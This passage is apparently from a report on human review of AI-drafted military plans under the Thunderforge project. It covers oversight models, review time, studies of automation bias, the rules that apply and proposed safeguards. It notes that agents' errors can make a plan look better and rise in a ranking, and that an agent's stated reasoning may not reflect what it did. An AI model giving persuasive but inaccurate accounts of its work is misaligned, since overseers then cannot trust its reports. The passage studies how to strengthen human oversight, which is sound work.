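Michael wants several models available so that the Pentagon never again relies on one company. That protects against losing a supplier but requires much more testing. If six agents could each run on any of three models, there would be 729 (3⁶) possible combinations. A command couldn't test them all, so it would have to approve a few and block the rest.

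## Human review of machine-made plans

Retesting the models will not remove every error from the drafts, and the officers who read them are the last people who can catch those errors before a commander decides. Scale AI and the DIU both say that people will stay in control of planning, but they describe that control differently, which affects how much of a plan anyone checks.

### In the loop and on the loop

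A person is in the loop when a machine can't take a step until that person approves it, and on the loop when the machine carries on by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The terms are most familiar from debates about weapons, where they are fairly easy to apply because an air defense battery either waits for an operator's permission to fire or fires unless the operator stops it.

A commander must approve an agent's draft plan before forces act on it. Officers may have days or weeks to catch a mistake, which an air defense crew never has. But a plan contains hundreds of small choices, and a commander can approve it when nobody has looked at most of them.

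In the island relief example, an officer in the loop at every step would see that the agent had picked the January port survey and could reject it before the agent calculated anything. An officer on the loop would let the agent finish, and the first thing they saw would probably be the table comparing the ship with the aircraft.

Scale wants planners to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. In the article beSpacific excerpted, Dan Tadross described being in the loop as "micromanaging a single process". Tadross and Jonker call manual review of every data packet a "fatal bottleneck" and say the change is far from surrendering human control.

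Scale AI uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" in an unusual way. Its white paper describes a commander on the loop as someone who receives courses of action to decide on. By the ordinary definition, that commander is still in the loop, because nothing happens without the commander's approval. The change would mainly affect the staff, who would no longer approve the steps that produce the options. Scale AI expects commanders to concentrate on "AI-curated options" and to step in only for decisions that a commander alone must make.

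### Whether the DIU and Scale want the same thing

The DIU wanted to speed up planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", according to the solicitation quoted by DefenseScoop, so it required that staff be able to review and change the software's output. Smith adds that the DIU wanted solutions that check the accuracy of information supplied by AI, and that it would consider bidders with strategies for testing the software and building trust in it.

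The two aims are formally compatible because the DIU asked for software that allows officers to check and edit its plans. Scale could meet that requirement in full by letting officers open every source and edit every paragraph, even if they had no time to do so and most of the output went unread.

On-the-loop planning and the DIU's condition conflict when agents produce more than a staff can check. Scale argues for on-the-loop planning because people reviewing each step slow it down, but the DIU's condition is useful only if people do review the work. A headquarters could satisfy both by letting agents work without interruption and then checking the plan thoroughly before it goes to the commander. Officers would be on the loop during drafting and in the loop for the final check. Whether that is practical depends on what the check has to cover and how long it takes.

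### What a reviewer has to check

If an agent drafts a plan to base refueling aircraft at an ally's airfield, an officer can check facts such as the runway's length against their date-stamped sources.

Checking the assumptions takes more work because the officer has to notice any that the draft leaves unstated, such as the ally's consent, and then ask someone who knows, such as the embassy.

A reviewer also has to consider options the agents left out, and can't find these by reading the draft more closely. If the agents dropped an option that used civilian tankers, it won't appear anywhere in the finished document. The reviewer needs either a record of what the agents discarded or an independent idea of the options.

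Other people need to review the legal and political limits. A command's lawyers can judge whether the agreement with the ally allows combat missions or only relief flights, and its political advisers can judge whether an attack launched from the ally's territory might bring down the ally's government. An agent can find the agreement, but it can't learn from it how the ally's cabinet would react this month.

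A planning staff without agents has to do all of this too, but officers who wrote a plan have already thought about many of these points while writing it, whereas a reviewer starts with a finished document.

### Six hours or sixty

Review time grows with the number of courses of action. Suppose each one contains 40 claims that an officer can check, and each check takes three minutes, enough to open the source, find the passage and look at its date. Checking one course of action then takes two hours, checking three takes six hours, and checking thirty takes 60 hours.

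| | 3 courses of action | 30 courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | 120 | 1,200 |
| Total time at 3 minutes a claim | 6 hours | 60 hours |
| Time for each of five officers | 1 hour 12 minutes | 12 hours |
| Total time if all the options share 25 of their 40 claims | 3.5 hours | About 24 hours |
| Wrong claims, if 2% are wrong | 2 or 3 | 24 |

These numbers are invented, and three minutes is optimistic for any check that requires a phone call. The calculation also covers only the facts, since assumptions, missing options and legal limits don't divide into three-minute checks. If officers had to review thirty courses of action in the same six hours, they would have 18 seconds for each claim.

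Software can reduce reviewers' workload. Options for the same operation share many facts, as the fourth row shows, so officers need to check the port's depth only once. A conventional program can also compare numbers with their sources and leave people the claims it can't settle.

Checking a sample saves more time but gives less assurance. If officers check 4 of the 40 claims in each of thirty courses of action, the work takes six hours. If a particular course of action contains two wrong claims, the chance that the four checks include at least one of them is only about 19%, so the sample can't clear the one plan that the commander picks. The staff could still learn something about the whole set from the sample, because if 5% of all the claims were wrong, the 120 checks would turn up about six errors, enough to raise suspicion.

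The staff could instead have software rank all thirty drafts and check only the top three. But a draft that overstates a port's unloading rate looks faster than it is and is more likely to reach the top three, while one that understates the rate is more likely to be dropped unchecked. The top three will therefore tend to contain more errors that make a plan look better than it is than the average draft does, and officers should check them more closely than the error rate in a random sample would suggest.

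### Evidence on automation bias

These estimates assume that officers check properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it broadly enough to include favoring the machine over contradictory information. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of omission matter at least as much in planning, since language models writing mission analysis briefs failed mostly by leaving things out.

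*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features, such as tail shape, to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features obscured. They gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

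Participants changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. Among people who received the AI's advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

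The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice, not just bias. The participants also got only a little over half of the practice pictures right, about what guessing would give, so taking advice was often sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

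To isolate automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see the right answer. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of these cases, and the cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Participants received a one-line recommendation about an aircraft and never used a chatbot, although the article describes the error as trusting a mistaken one.

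Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training probably explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have resisted bad advice because they could do the job themselves. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and in the larger experiment people who did better in practice switched less often. That would be worrying for planning, because agents could take away the practice that makes officers good at it.

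The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and fewer than half of the invited cadets participated. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Experienced soldiers may instead reject a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments and showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion.

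This is the closest of the experiments to real military work, and it is good evidence against assuming that soldiers simply obey software. However, someone deciding on a strike knows that people may die, while the harm in a planning document is much less visible. An officer who would question a recommended target may accept a fuel figure in a logistics annex without checking it. The explanatory features also need care, because making people more willing to accept advice helps only if the advice is right.

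Research on teams is more relevant to a planning staff than research on individuals. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which flight crews given wrong cues by an automated system followed them more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. A tool that reduced arguing between staff sections would remove an unwritten check on their plans.

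Better agents won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose 2% of an agent's claims are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 0.4% of the claims in the final plan are wrong. If a new version halves the error rate to 1%, but reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors, that share rises to 0.5%.

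None of these experiments tested officers reviewing a long plan written by a language model. The experiment with 9,000 adults may also understate the problem, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who receives an agent's draft usually has no answer of their own to defend.

### Losing the skill to check

Officers who stop drafting plans will in time have less planning experience to draw on when they review them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this deskilling in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, and argue that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations may erode people's ability to make complex assessments independently. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, Joey Gagnard warns that reducing planning to a button click could weaken critical analysis in later generations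 of leaders.

Neither offers measurements, and the loss of planning skill would be hard to measure because it would happen slowly. A staff that starts using agents today still has officers who learned to plan by hand, so early trials will show the tools at their best. The loss would matter most when the network fails and the staff has to plan without agents.

Defenders of the agents reply that human staffs aren't reliable either. Officers working through the night on a crisis plan copy the wrong number, forget an assumption, or fall back on the kind of operation they know. Gagnard himself thinks agents could counter the last of these by suggesting approaches outside officers' experience. Scale says agents reduce both bias and fatigue. People under pressure can also ignore a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS Vincennes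 correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. She cites the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the plane's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and the flight manual tells the pilot to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely.

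The example shows that human control isn't always safer, but a catapult launch is a poor model for a war plan. Navy crews have repeated the launch many thousands of times under similar conditions, and they know within seconds whether it worked. A theater war plan may never be used, and if it is, nobody can rerun the war to see whether a different plan would have done better. Planning tasks that do repeat, such as calculating how long a convoy takes to load, are better candidates for removing human control.

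The fair comparison is between an agent's draft checked by tired officers and a draft that tired officers wrote themselves, as the reply about tired staffs holds. No public test has compared the two. But fatigue affects reviewers as well as authors, and tired people are bad at monotonous tasks such as reading 120 claims of which two or three are wrong. The argument from fatigue is stronger for agents that criticize plans. An agent that reads an officer's draft at three in the morning can catch a copied number, and the officer still gets the practice of writing the plan.

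### Which rules apply

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known US rule on military autonomy, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. US policy on these weapons asks for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover planning software or other decision-support systems, which analyze intelligence, recommend targets or present commanders with ranked courses of action. They attribute the gap to a presumption that such tools preserve human judgment because they only shape decisions about force, but in their view the software narrows the choices before the human sees them.

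So if an agent drafts a plan that assigns aircraft to strike forty targets, the directive applies to any autonomous weapons the aircraft carry but not to the agent that drafted the plan. Other rules come closer:

| Rule or document | What it provides | Bearing on planning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | None for the planning software itself |
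| Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | A Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models | Probably covers the models, once the framework exists |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Training so that personnel understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Covers military AI in general, but is not legally binding |
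| The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and the DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines | Worksheets for planning, development and deployment, due before release | Scale says it must comply with both |
| Thunderforge solicitation (2024) | Software that lets staff review, modify and compare its output | Direct, but the final terms of the agreement are not public |

The law for fiscal year 2026 is the most important recent addition, because Congress passed it after language models had entered military use. But it concerns the assessment of AI models. Commands are already using these tools, though the framework for judging them isn't ready, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing in the meantime. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasized speed instead.

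International texts add little. In May 2025 a United Nations expert group drafted wording under which states would detect and reduce automation bias, but the group deals with lethal autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, gives the two commands a reason to train their planners but no standard for deciding whether the training worked.

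The worksheets are probably the most immediate constraint on Thunderforge, although the completed ones are not public. They apply before the software is released, so they can establish that a tool has an audit trail, but whether officers use it in a crisis is up to the headquarters. No public rule specifies what share of a machine-drafted plan officers at INDOPACOM or EUCOM must check, who signs for the check, or what record they must keep of it.

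Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. For AI that helps select targets or recommends lethal force, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement. Officers would review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would review the systems. These proposals fit targeting better than planning, because a plan does not correspond to a single engagement. A closer equivalent for planning would be for the officer responsible for each annex to sign a statement identifying the claims the staff had checked and those it had taken from the agents unchecked. The commander would then know how far to trust each part.

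### Comparing the proposed safeguards

The most popular proposal is to have agents log their reasoning. Gagnard advises the Pentagon to reject any vendor whose agents use "proprietary reasoning" that is hard to audit, and wants software to record why it chose one course of action over another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to preserve their reasoning in a form people can read. Scale's white paper warns that a convincing explanation can be wrong, but it also lists step-by-step reasoning among the features that make Scale's alerting system, a related product, "a trusted partner".

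A record of what an agent did is more reliable than the reasons it gave. A log of the documents it opened, the numbers it sent to the simulator and the options it dropped would let an officer find the January port survey, whatever the agent's explanation said, and see options that are missing from the finished plan. If each of 120 claims rests on five recorded steps, the log has 600 entries. Nobody will read them all, so officers would use the log to follow up particular doubts and to investigate after something goes wrong.

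Logs can also discourage commanders from rejecting the AI's advice. Gagnard asks what happens to a commander who ignores the advice and then loses a battle. If superiors punish that commander, later ones will learn to follow the advice regardless. A log of every rejected recommendation would make such punishment easier, so the Pentagon should decide in advance how investigators may use it.

Scale's own red teams attack the software, but a planning staff also needs a red team to attack the plan. Its members should come from outside both Scale and the team that worked with the agents. They can look for missing assumptions and political problems, which no program checks well. However, a crisis staff is short of time and rarely has three experienced planners to spare for this work.

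A red team can also measure how well officers review plans by planting ten known errors in a practice draft and counting how many the officers find. If they find seven, along with 14 errors that the agent made itself, the agent probably made about 20, so about six remain. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and ten is too few for precision. Still, a headquarters that ran the test every few months would notice if its officers were checking less carefully. The staff should use exercise material for the test, since a planted error left in a real plan would be dangerous.

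Having officers write one course of action by hand deals best with missing options and lost skill. They would have to finish it before seeing the agents' drafts, for the same reason that participants in the aircraft experiments answered first. The staff could then run the human and machine options through the same wargame without labels. If only the human option uses civilian tankers, the staff learns that the agents overlooked something. Writing an option by hand would use up some of the time the agents saved. Officers under pressure might also write a token option to satisfy the rule, as staffs already sometimes do when doctrine requires several.

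Limits on scope are the simplest safeguard to enforce. Scale suggests "graded delegation", in which machines get more freedom where effects are reversible and humans directly decide matters such as escalation. It cites a 2020 case in which a Pentagon AI office tested software that spots intruders on security cameras. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did badly at dawn and dusk. The office's instructions let bases halve their guard force in the good conditions and told them to use the maximum number of guards at dawn and dusk, or even switch the system off.

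A planning agent could come with similar instructions. Going by the *MA-Bench* results, language models might reasonably draft the list of limits on the command, where they did best, while officers write the list of what the commander still needs to know, where the models did worst. But the instructions would have to be based on tests of Thunderforge itself, because its agents have tools and documents that the tested models lacked.

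A command can also limit the number of drafts. If checking each course of action takes two officer-hours, a staff with twelve to spare can properly review six, so agents should send it no more than six, however many they generate and simulate. The rule is blunt, and the earlier warning about flattering errors still applies to the six drafts the staff receives. A commander would be tempted to drop the limit in a crisis, when agents can offer thirty options and the staff has the least time to check them. Setting the number in peacetime and making the commander sign for any exception would help.
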